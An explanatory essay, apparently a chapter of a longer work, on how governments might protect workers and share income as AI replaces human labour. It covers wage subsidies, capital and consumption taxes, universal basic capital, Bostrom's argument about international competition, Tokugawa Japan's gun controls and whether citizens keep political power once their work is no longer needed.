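A wage subsidy closes the cost gap by making the person cheaper to employ. On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law that pays local newsrooms to employ journalists, according to Rebuild Local News' *California's Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026). For tax years 2027 to 2031, a newsroom can claim $20,000 a year for each journalist it keeps on full-time, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Local News Outlet Refundable Tax Credit*. Each new hire earns a credit of $15,000, according to the NewsGuild, a journalists' union. The credit is refundable, so a newsroom that owes no tax gets the money in cash.

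AI can't have caused most of the decline that prompted the law. The number of local journalists per 100,000 Americans fell from roughly 40 in 2002 to 7.8, according to Rebuild Local News, and much of that drop came before AI chatbots were available. Still, the credit works the same way whatever threatens the job.

Suppose a reporter costs $70,000 a year. With the credit, the newsroom pays $50,000, so it keeps the reporter if an equally good AI system costs more than that. If the AI costs $5,000, the newsroom saves $45,000 by replacing the reporter, even though it loses the credit. The town's tutors would need even more help because they cost $50 an hour more than AI. Over a 2,000-hour year, that difference is $100,000, five times California's credit.

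Some of the money also pays for jobs that were safe anyway. If a newsroom with ten journalists would otherwise have cut one, a subsidy of $20,000 per journalist costs the state $200,000 a year to save one job. That could still be good value if the other $180,000 keeps the paper in business.

The credit is easier to enforce than a human-only rule because the state needs to know only whether the newsroom employs the person. A May 2026 version of the bill required at least 30 hours of work a week for more than half the year and annual pay of at least $35,000, according to the California Franchise Tax Board. Officials can check both against payroll records. But a reporter who lets AI write the articles still keeps the salary, so the credit protects reporters' incomes and job titles better than reporting itself.

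California pays for the programme by ending a corporate tax break on executive pay above $1 million, but the California Department of Finance's *Bill Analysis* (2026) still opposed the bill. New York, Illinois and New Mexico have smaller versions, with yearly budgets of $30 million, $5 million and $4 million, according to the Courier-Herald's *California trying to save local newsroom jobs, again*. A state can afford to subsidise an occupation as small as local journalism, but it would struggle to subsidise every office worker, especially if their wages were its main source of tax.

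### Why the owners of machines could end up with the income

If the subsidies become too expensive, the remaining option is to let people lose the work and give them an income from somewhere else. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work out where that income would be. They describe the economy with one equation:

$$Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).$$

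Output $Y$ requires both physical capital $K$ and instructions for using it. Capital includes computers and robots as well as ordinary equipment and buildings. The instructions come from human thinking $H$ or from AI software, and $G$ describes how the two combine.

Suppose a town has 150 robots and 100 people. Each robot needs one operator and makes goods worth $100 a day. Only 100 robots can run, so output is $10,000 a day. The owners of the 50 idle robots bid for operators until wages reach almost $100 a day.

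Then someone writes software that can operate a robot, and competing sellers offer it for $1 a day. All 150 robots now run, and output rises to $15,000. No owner will pay a human operator more than $1 a day. Running the software on all the robots costs $150, and the robots' owners keep the other $14,850.

People lost their income because operators stopped being scarce, and software earns little for the same reason. Robots and computing power are now scarce, and Growiec and colleagues find that, in the limit, the owners of that equipment receive nearly all income. Software's share may rise sharply before equipment becomes the bottleneck, and a seller with no competitors could charge far more than $1.

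All this assumes that AI can do every essential task. If some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks, where their labour is scarce, and keep a stable share of income. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that a dramatic and lasting fall in the labour share is highly unlikely because displaced workers are unlikely to leave the job market for good. That describes past automation reasonably well. But people can all have jobs and still receive a small share of income, like the clerk on 20 cents an hour.

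### How high would the tax have to be?

Suppose output stays at 100 while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers then earn 10 and the owners of capital earn 90. Bringing workers' income back to 60 means transferring 50 from the owners, a tax of 56% on capital income.

If output triples, workers earn 30 and owners earn 270. A tax of only 20% on the owners' income raises 54, which brings the workers to 84. That is well above the 60 they started with, but only 28% of the new total.

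| | Output stays at 100 | Output triples to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' earnings | 10 | 30 |
| Capital income | 90 | 270 |
| Tax that gives workers 60 | 56% | 11% |
| Tax that gives workers 60% of output | 56% | 56% |

So a light tax can keep people as well off as they were, but keeping them level with the owners takes a heavy one. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* has a similar result for a tax on the workers whose skills go into building AI. As AI improves, the tax rate needed to preserve displaced workers' old living standard rises and then falls, while the rate needed to preserve their share of output keeps rising. If one company controls AI, a tax on its profits alone can't pay for the old living standard early on, because those profits start out smaller than the workers' losses.

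The 20% tax estimate is also a little low, because owners have to spend part of their 270 on replacing worn-out and outdated machines. If that takes 90, they have 180 left, and raising 54 requires a tax of 30%.

### What is left to tax

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI may gradually erode this tax base, and then the other main one, human consumption. Governments would then have less revenue when they most needed it for redistribution.

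*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, restates their formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the government can raise at most 46% of national income by taxing labour when capital's share is 40%, but less than 10% when it is 90%. If national income started at 100 and tripled as capital's share rose from 40% to 90%, the most the government could raise from labour would still fall from 46 to about 29.

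Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 partly to replace this kind of lost revenue. Rebelo and colleagues reply that automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model, so there is no lost revenue to replace. In that model, non-routine workers keep earning more and paying more tax, so Gates has a better case if AI replaces them as well.

A token tax charges for AI use by the token, a small chunk of text that language models read and write. Growiec and colleagues expect it to reduce inequality for a while, but they rank it last in the long run because it takes a percentage of the income from software, which shrinks towards nothing. In the robot town, a 50% tax raises $75 a day from software and $7,425 from the robots' income.

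That ranking depends on how the government sets the tax. A flat charge of $50 a day for each robot's software would raise $7,500, since owners would still rather pay $51 than leave a robot idle. But this charge would in effect be a tax on robots, and owners could try to avoid it by writing their own software. Taxing the robots and computers directly would be simpler. Another proposal in the same survey would make companies buy a tradable permit before they build any, and distribute the proceeds to all citizens as a dividend. Because companies would pay in advance, they couldn't avoid the charge by hiding profits, though officials would have to watch for unlicensed construction.

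Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, think consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue when AI has displaced much human work but people still do most of the consuming. A steady tax on spending doesn't penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. The paper also distinguishes AI that people use as a final service from AI that firms use to produce other things. On that principle, a government might tax an AI companion but not an AI system that designs medicines.

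The drawback of a consumption tax is that the rich spend so little of their income. An owner who earns $100 million, spends $2 million and reinvests the rest pays $400,000 under a 20% tax, or 0.4% of income. A family that spends everything it earns pays about 17%. Sharing the revenue equally would give most families back more than they paid in tax, but the owner's fortune would keep growing.

Consumption taxes also fail if AI systems come to control and absorb most of what the economy produces, since they might build more data centres instead of buying consumer goods. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting. A government that taxes AI's resources heavily today will have less to tax later, just as someone who catches too many fish this year leaves fewer to breed. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future.

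Land avoids most of these problems, because nobody can move it abroad or make less of it when the tax goes up. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the income from such fixed assets heavily, and they include radio spectrum and unique datasets. But there isn't enough of it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the share of world income from natural resources at no more than about 5% in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. With output at 300, taking all of it would raise 15, less than a third of what the 20% capital tax raises. (Urban land would add to that, but much of its value comes from being near other people, which may matter less to a robot factory.)

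### A payment or a share?

A government that has raised the money can pay everyone a basic income. It could instead give everyone a stake in the machines, which economists call universal basic capital. In Growiec and colleagues' version, people receive the income from their stake but can't sell it. Otherwise people who needed cash would sell their stakes to wealthier buyers, and ownership would concentrate again.

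According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer families who have wealth often hold it in a house, which isn't used to produce or run AI.

If capital income is 270, a basic income that costs 54 pays out the same amount as a one-fifth stake in all capital. If capital income then doubles, the stake pays 108, while the basic income stays at 54 until legislators raise it. They could keep the two equal by tying the basic income to capital income. Growiec and colleagues still prefer the stake because they suspect that owners will respond to a tax by hiding capital, moving it abroad and lobbying for payments that grow more slowly than profits.

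It is not clear that a stake is safer. A legislature can raid a public fund about as easily as it can freeze a payment. Investors who expect the government to take a fifth of every new company will also invest less, much as they would under a 20% tax. A stake does have the clear advantage that nobody has to guess how profitable AI will be. If profits are lower than expected, the fund pays little and the government owes nothing more.

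There are several ways to fill such a fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have generative AI companies pay a tax in shares. Another plan in Growiec and colleagues' survey would base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so that moving its head office abroad wouldn't reduce what it owes.

Trials of basic income have generally found that recipients work only slightly less and feel better and more secure, but no country has adopted a basic income permanently. The trials took place in economies where nearly everyone else was working and paying tax.

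### The case for taxing capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution has to include wealth itself. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When owners accumulated more hammers than workers could use, hammers lost value and wages rose, which limited the owners' share. This would no longer happen if robots could use the hammers.

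Small differences in returns then compound. A fortune that grows by 8% a year is 47 times larger after 50 years, while savings that grow by 5% are 11 times larger. Large investors also have better access to private companies, which hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Without a steeply progressive global tax on capital, Trammell and Patel expect those who are richest when full automation arrives, or their heirs, to end up with nearly everything.

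They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People would have spent around half of what they leave behind if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living does.

But capital can leave a country that taxes it, and they give three reasons why full automation would make leaving easier. First, owners move capital mostly by investing their new money elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. With returns of 5% a year, it takes around a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. With returns of 100%, it takes less than a year. Capital also moves faster when equipment wears out quickly, and the processors used for AI already lose about 30% of their value a year.

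Second, robot factories don't have to be near workers, as today's factories do. Third, new technology may let owners put productive equipment in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax it.

Punishing tax havens would also become harder. Havens have small economies today because their populations are small, so larger countries can threaten them without losing much. In 2010 the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it, even with a small population, and might threaten them in return. Trammell and Patel's main hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

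### Would workers end up paying the tax?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He accepts that the labour share may fall a long way but thinks it would reach zero only under extreme assumptions. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at everything, capital would have to keep accumulating forever for the share to reach zero, so each new machine must always earn enough to be worth building. Fast progress makes that harder, because machines are soon out of date. If they lose 30% of their value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, every new machine has to return 33% a year, however many there already are.

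The objection to the tax is more damaging. Suppose savers would rather spend their money than earn less than 5% after tax. Under a 50% tax, a machine must earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn 7%. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall, while owners still earn 5%. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving to a tax haven, but it couldn't make people save. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the capital stock shrinks when governments tax it.

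How much this hurts workers depends on how much of their income still comes from wages. Suppose a 56% tax on capital income eventually shrinks output by 30%, from 100 to 70, and the government gives workers all the revenue. With a labour share of 60%, wages fall from 60 to 42 and the tax raises 16, so workers end up with 58, slightly less than they had without the tax. With a labour share of 10%, wages fall from 10 to 7 and the tax raises 35, so workers end up with 42, more than four times what they had.

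Albrecht is therefore mostly right about the present, and Trammell and Patel are mostly right about the world they describe. A government that introduces a heavy capital tax while most people still live on wages could make them poorer for decades, but if it waits until wages have collapsed, the capital may already have moved.

Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth. If it cut growth from 10% a year to 8% but raised workers' share of output from 10% to 60%, workers would be better off with the tax for almost a century. It would therefore benefit people alive today, though perhaps not their great-grandchildren.

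A flat tax on consumption is an alternative to a capital tax. In a January 2026 addition to the essay, Trammell accepts that in a simple model of a fully automated economy, such a tax, with the revenue shared equally, would redistribute income without discouraging saving. It wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating, which matters to anyone who worries about the owners' power as well as their spending.

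### What the money doesn't replace

If the town taxed Ana's company and paid the tutors what they used to earn, the tutors would have their income back but not their pupils. They would also have less power, because people who live on a payment have nothing to withhold that compares with a tutor's lessons. Families and schools that needed a tutor used to have to listen to what the tutor wanted, because the tutor could refuse to teach.

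This is partly why Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership and not only income. Shares can carry votes, which give shareholders at least a small say in what the company does. If people instead own a stake in a public fund, its managers may hold those votes. In that case people depend on the government for their income, as they would with a basic income, and they receive it only as long as voters can make the government pay.

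## What happens when competitors elsewhere do not follow the rule?

Voters can pressure their own government but not those of neighbouring countries. If a country taxes AI or reserves work for people while its neighbours let AI do everything, the neighbours become outside competitors, as Basel was for the weavers of Augsburg. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that no single state can maintain such a policy permanently.

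### Bostrom's argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a world of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Some outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised software, perhaps until nobody conscious is left. Others give up humour, friendship and games to work without a break. Uploads that keep these pleasures, which Bostrom calls "eudaemonic" from the Greek word for flourishing, get less done and so lose ground. He sees no good reason to rule this future out, though he doesn't predict it. People who compete with cheaper AI are in much the same position as the eudaemonic uploads.

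His argument has five steps.

1. Competition may favour agents that lack what we value.
2. Nobody can reliably stop such agents from arising, because some people would choose to become one.
3. A society can still change which agents do best, by using laws, taxes and subsidies.
4. A state that does this gives up some output, so it loses ground to states that care only about output.
5. Only a world without rival states can therefore keep the policy up.

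Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise the eudaemonic type than ban outsourcing, though he would consider a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds of agent. If AI saves $5 an hour on one task and $500 an hour on another, a ban gives up both savings. A tax of $20 an hour keeps people in the $5 task, lets AI do the $500 one and raises money for the subsidy. Bostrom wouldn't protect every kind of work. He thinks even robots that own property could be good for people if they left people with a smaller share of a much larger total.

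He doubts that people could protect what they value just by paying for it themselves. Stronger agents might rob them or buy favourable laws, and people's values might drift. Each person would also be tempted to let others pay.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order without rival powers, in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level. That agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a stable alliance of leading powers, and it might interfere little in daily life.

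He also warns that such an order could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. Today, people can leave a badly run state, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. People living under a bad singleton would have no other state to flee to or learn from, and good enough surveillance might make it impossible to overthrow. Competition between states puts a state at a disadvantage if it protects its workers, but it also limits how badly a state can treat them, so people who want protection have good reason to fear Bostrom's remedy.

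### How quickly would a country fall behind?

Bostrom points out that a group can be "outcompeted" in two senses. It can lose its resources until it dies out, or it can survive, perhaps with as many members as before, while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He considers even the second a disaster, because the winners use up space and matter that could have supported better lives. But he is thinking about the whole future of intelligent life, and a worker who wants a decent living for the next 30 years may not mind much if another country gets richer faster.

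Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year. One protects human work and grows at a rate $g$ of 3% a year, while the other grows at a rate $G$ of 10%. Both rates are purely illustrative. After $t$ years, the slower country's share of their joint output is

$$\frac{(1+g)^t}{(1+g)^t + (1+G)^t}.$$

After 20 years, the country that follows the rule produces 181 and its rival produces 673, so its share of their combined output is about 21%. After 40 years its share is 7%. But if its population hasn't changed, its people are on average 81% richer after 20 years than at the start.

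This example assumes that protection lowers annual growth by seven percentage points, which would take extremely broad protection. Milder policies have much smaller effects.

| Effect of protection | Output after 20 years | Share of joint output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 673 | 50% |
| Costs 3% of output, once | 653 | 49% |
| Keeps 15% of the economy from growing at all | 587 | 47% |
| Cuts growth from 10% to 8% | 466 | 41% |
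| Cuts growth from 10% to 3% | 181 | 21% |

A loss of 3% is roughly what García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas estimated for India's reservations for small firms. The 15% row describes a country that reserves teaching, nursing and childcare for people. Output in those fields never grows, while everything else grows at 10%. The country's share never falls below 46%, however long it keeps this policy.

Any lasting gap in growth rates, by contrast, eventually reduces the slower country's share to almost nothing. If it grows at 8% a year while its competitor grows at 10%, its share falls from half to 41% after 20 years and 29% after 50. The danger comes from rules that cover work that growth depends on, such as research or building power stations, and from taxes that discourage investment. A rule about primary school teachers is much less risky, unless children elsewhere learn far more from AI.

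Bostrom is therefore right in his fourth step that protection usually reduces output, but a country that gives up some output doesn't necessarily keep falling further behind. It can copy what its rivals invent, which narrows the gap. Bostrom expected the loss to come quickly, partly because uploads could copy themselves fast.

### Can a smaller country defend itself?

If both countries in the example start by spending 3% of their output on their armed forces, the slower one has to raise its spending to 11% after 20 years to match its rival. After 40 years it has to spend 42%, which no country could sustain for long in peacetime.

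But a country can deter an attack without matching its rival's economy. South Korea's economy is roughly 60 times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea survives with the help of nuclear weapons, a great deal of artillery and Chinese support. North Korea is not a model to follow, since its people are very poor, but it shows that a country can have a tiny share of output without being conquered.

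Defence also depends on more than spending. If the faster country's AI invents a weapon that old defences can't stop, the slower one could be in danger while its share is still 40%. It may also depend on its rival for chips or medicines, so the rival can threaten it without using force. Bostrom notes that strict property rights might let the losing side keep what it already owns, but nobody reliably enforces those rights between states the way courts can between neighbours.

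A country that wants to protect workers for a long time therefore has good reason to exempt its armed forces and weapons research from the rule. The exemption does little harm to the protected workers, because few teachers or nurses compete with military AI.

### Which work can cross a border?

A foreign company can translate a contract, write software, keep a firm's accounts or read an X-ray from abroad, but it can't cut someone's hair or change an elderly patient's sheets. A human-only rule is much easier to maintain for haircuts than for translation, because a customer who wants a cheaper haircut has to travel.

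Many jobs combine work that must be done in person with work that can be done from abroad. A nurse lifts patients and also writes notes, and a foreign AI system could write the notes. Distance gives the town's in-person tutors some protection, but a family can still buy an online lesson from an AI company overseas. As robots improve, foreign companies may be able to do more physical work from abroad too, but the robot would still have to be in the country, where an inspector could find it.

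The government can also keep some work in the country by refusing to recognise the same work done abroad. A court can accept filings only from locally licensed lawyers, and a city can require a local engineer's signature on building plans. Customers then need local professionals even if a foreign AI has done the drafting, so these rules protect the professionals' fees more than their work.

Protecting local work still affects exports. Suppose a factory sells a machine for $100, of which $5 pays for handling at the port. If a staffing rule doubles that charge, the machine costs $105, and some foreign customers buy elsewhere. But if exports fall sharply, the country's currency and relative wages usually fall too, until its goods are cheap enough to sell abroad. The economist Paul Krugman argued in 1994 that countries don't go out of business as companies do. A country that falls behind usually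 ends up poorer than its neighbours.

### Taxes, bans and treaties

Suppose human translation costs $60 an hour and AI does the same work for $10. If the government puts a $50 tax on AI translation at home, it needs the same tax on AI translation from abroad, or customers will buy it there.

Collecting the money is feasible. The European Union already makes foreign companies charge value-added tax on digital services they sell to European consumers. Finding out whether a person or AI did the work is much harder.

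The EU's carbon border levy is the closest existing model. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have owed a charge based on the emissions from making them. Inspectors can visit a steelworks, and officials use a default figure when an importer has no verified data. A government could likewise treat every foreign translation as AI-made unless the seller proved otherwise. But a human translator abroad who couldn't prove they had done the work themselves would have to charge $110, so the policy would in practice be a tariff on foreign translation, and other countries might retaliate.

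Officials could catch some cheats by comparing sales with staff numbers. If a translator manages 2,500 words a day, a firm with 20 translators can produce about a million words a month. If it sells five million, AI is translating most of them. Officials would miss a firm that sells a plausible amount while its staff only approve AI drafts, and the check works badly for software or advice, because their output isn't measured in words.

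A border tax protects only the home market. A translator who sells to foreign customers still has to compete with AI priced at $10. India's exemption for larger manufacturers that exported most of their output suggests one solution. A country could similarly allow AI in work for export but require people to do the work sold at home. Its own citizens would then pay more than foreigners for the same service.

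Banning foreign AI services is a crude measure, and people can easily get round it. In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and that more people used tools to bypass the block. A ban also does little to stop people from running AI models they have already downloaded to their own computers, because nothing crosses the border after the download.

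A treaty could bring competitors in other countries under the same rule. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. But it helped that customs officers could test canisters for those chemicals and that manufacturers found affordable substitutes. Large countries can also negotiate exemptions. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax on the profits of big multinational companies, but the United States objected to the terms, and in January 2026 the others agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main provisions.

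A treaty that taxed computing power would be easier to verify than one that regulated whether a person or an AI translated a contract. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and inspectors wouldn't have to know what each chip was doing. But the tax would raise the price of AI for every use, including medical research, and it would have to be enormous to protect a translator who charges $60.

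A treaty also doesn't need to cover the whole world to be useful. Suppose a group of countries produces 80% of world output, and its rules cut its annual growth from 10% to 8% while the other countries keep growing at 10%. The outsiders would need about 75 years to catch up. A large enough alliance could protect people for a lifetime, though not forever, without creating anything like a singleton.

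### Japan's guns

The best-known story of a country giving up a powerful technology comes from Japan. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, told it in a short book in 1979. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

*A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarises Perrin's account of how Japan gave up guns. Portuguese sailors brought them to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and by 1575 one army could send 10,000 gunmen into battle. The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had spent their careers mastering the sword and hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot. From 1603, the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, took control of gun-making and allowed very little of it. Guns fell out of use and stayed so until 1853, when an American naval squadron arrived and showed the Japanese that they couldn't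 defend themselves.

Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology. Watt, a historian, doubted that the example of a closed feudal society during a long peace could prove anything so general.

Japanese historians object that the Japanese never gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that villagers in the Matsumoto domain, a territory that a lord governed under the shogun, had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. The households used the guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The rules on carrying weapons mostly concerned swords, and rulers meant the rules to distinguish warriors from everyone else.

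The government restricted the use of guns more than their ownership. In 1610 it threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears to fight over land or water. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would shoot the other, and they mostly kept to it, apart from a major uprising in 1637–38.

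Perrin's claims about manufacturing are better supported. The shoguns required official approval for gun orders. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, reports that gunsmiths in Sakai, a major centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but at most about 500 a year by around 1700. The government paid gunsmiths in another centre a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they wouldn't sell weapons illegally. Gun design also stagnated. The Japanese knew about flintlocks, a more advanced firing mechanism, from 1643 but never adopted them widely.

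These controls lasted for more than two centuries because Japan had something like a singleton. The shoguns tightly limited foreign trade, and no foreign army threatened the country. They also made the lords spend long periods in the capital and keep their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. Some lords still cheated. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, from the Japanese transport ministry MLIT, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making and set up a hidden gun works that ran until the nineteenth century.

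Japan's history under the shoguns supports Bostrom's claim that central control and a lack of outside rivals can hold back a useful technology. It also supports his warning, since the shoguns kept control through hostages and threats of massacre. The protection did Japan little harm for generations, but it became a serious disadvantage within a few years of foreign warships arriving. The shogun had to let the lords rearm, and some of them helped to overthrow his government in 1868.

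Restricting AI would be harder than restricting guns was in Tokugawa Japan, because companies can profit from better AI every day, while lords in peacetime had little use for better guns. Also, no large country today is as isolated as Japan was then. The closest parallel to the Tokugawa policy would be to let people use AI widely, as villagers used guns, while controlling who may make it and banning some uses.

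### Workers and the AI race in 2026

The American government treats AI as a race it must win. In *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House says the country is competing for global dominance and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could make America lose its lead of six to nine months over China.

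In September, President Trump played down the need for checks on AI development and said he didn't want to give up America's edge over China. He accepted a need for some regulation but gave no specifics (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

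A law about who may teach algebra in California would hardly affect a lead of six to nine months, because it limits AI in one job without limiting how fast companies build it. Very broad limits on use might affect the lead, since sales help pay for the next model. Politicians can use a general appeal to the AI race against either kind of rule, because the appeal doesn't depend on whether the rule would affect the lead.

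Bostrom similarly predicted that a state that expects to fall behind may abandon its policy before it has lost anything. The American statements fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it, because an administration that dislikes regulation has reason to mention China anyway.

China's government is trying to spread AI quickly and protect employment at the same time. In August 2025 its State Council set targets of more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027, and 90% by 2030. On 10 October 2026, Li Zhong, a vice minister responsible for employment, announced an initiative to promote jobs in response to AI, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026).

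The State Council's guidelines followed on 23 October. They give priority to AI in industries with labour shortages or dangerous conditions, Yicai Global reported. The job-risk assessments would cover high-impact AI projects, according to *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026). The guidelines also call for stronger social security for people in flexible employment and for changes in how the country distributes income, Xinhua reported.

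Introducing AI first where workers are scarce is a sensible way to protect jobs without losing much output, because it fills posts that would otherwise stay empty. Slowing it down in industries that employ many people loses more output. China can accept that loss where a business serves only Chinese customers, such as a restaurant, but many of its clothing and electronics factories sell abroad. If officials ask those factories to automate slowly, the factories still have to compete with ones in Vietnam and Mexico that are free to automate faster.

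## Who would enforce the advantage once human labour is not needed?

A protection lasts only as long as a government is willing to enforce it. Politicians have good reason to look after workers now, because workers vote, pay taxes, serve in the army and can strike. If AI takes over the work, people could lose much of that influence just when they most need the state's help.

### Why power might follow work

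Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have mostly served their citizens because they needed them. A government that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

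Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series The Intelligence Curse. They accept that parents will probably still want human teachers, but doubt that governments will still have reason to fund schools. Educated workers pay more tax, so governments recover some of what they spend on schools, but that return disappears if AI does the work. California's law requiring public school teachers to be human doesn't oblige the state to keep hiring them.

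The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

1. States depend on their citizens for work, taxes and soldiers. Anyone can check this in a national budget.
2. That dependence helped ordinary people win votes, schools and welfare. Scholars dispute how much it helped, but there is good evidence for part of the claim.
3. AI will remove most of the dependence. This is a forecast about technology.
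4. People will then lose the means to keep what they won. This is conjecture, because no state has ever been able to do without people's work.

Trammell and Patel credit Ben Garfinkel with the last step. On this view, industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and they will lose their political power once AI takes that economic power away.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

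Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although poorer voters were likely to tax the rich. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite feared a revolution and couldn't prevent one just by promising money.

Suppose rulers can calm an angry population by paying each poor person $10 a year, while a revolution would bring each of them $6 a year from then on. If the poor can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, rulers will have to pay in those years. The payments will average $8 a year, so the poor do better to take the money. If they can threaten revolt in only two years out of ten, payments will average about $2 a year, so over the long run they do better to revolt while they can. Rulers can prevent this by giving them the vote, which lets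 them award themselves $10 every year.

This means a well-organised working class may get welfare instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state in the nineteenth century.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether fear of revolution led European rulers to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. They couldn't measure fear directly, so they used revolutions in neighbouring countries, which would have alarmed rulers and encouraged rebels at home. One extra revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a voting reform. Unmeasured differences between countries might mean that those near a revolution were about to reform anyway, but these differences could explain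 the whole result only if they mattered at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones, such as income and education.

Rulers can also respond to a threat with force. In Aidt and Jensen's model, slightly simplified, they prefer sharing power to repression when

$$S > \frac{y_A - y_D}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $S$ is what it costs them to put down a revolt, $y_A$ and $y_D$ are their yearly incomes under autocracy and democracy, and $\beta$ is how much they value a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. If democracy would cost them $1 billion a year and $\beta$ is 0.95, the right-hand side is $20 billion. They share power if repression costs $30 billion, but repress if automated surveillance and police drones cut that cost to $5 billion. Automation could also raise the right-hand side, because owners who receive nearly all of a country's income have more to lose from voters who want to tax it.

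This condition describes rulers deciding whether to grant the vote, but people in most rich countries already have it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that people who have the vote cannot lose it. They acknowledge that coups happen, but think it is fairly difficult to exclude people once political parties have formed. Their theory therefore gives more reason to expect dictatorships with advanced AI to stay dictatorships than to expect existing democracies to collapse.

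They also accept that other things helped to spread the vote, including changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class. They think these explanations apply especially to votes for women, who are half the electorate.

### Can people keep power without being useful?

Valuable work has never guaranteed political power, because workers gain power from their work only if they can safely withhold it. Enslaved people grew most of the American South's cotton and had no political rights. Foreigners make up more than nine tenths of Qatar's workforce, but they can't vote there, and the government can deport them.

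Trammell and Patel draw a more hopeful conclusion from a similar point. They think power can come from being able to disrupt a society as well as from being necessary to it, and that people could keep some of that power after their work loses its value. They compare it to fitness, which people used to get from physical work and now get at the gym. They don't explain in detail what the political equivalent would be.

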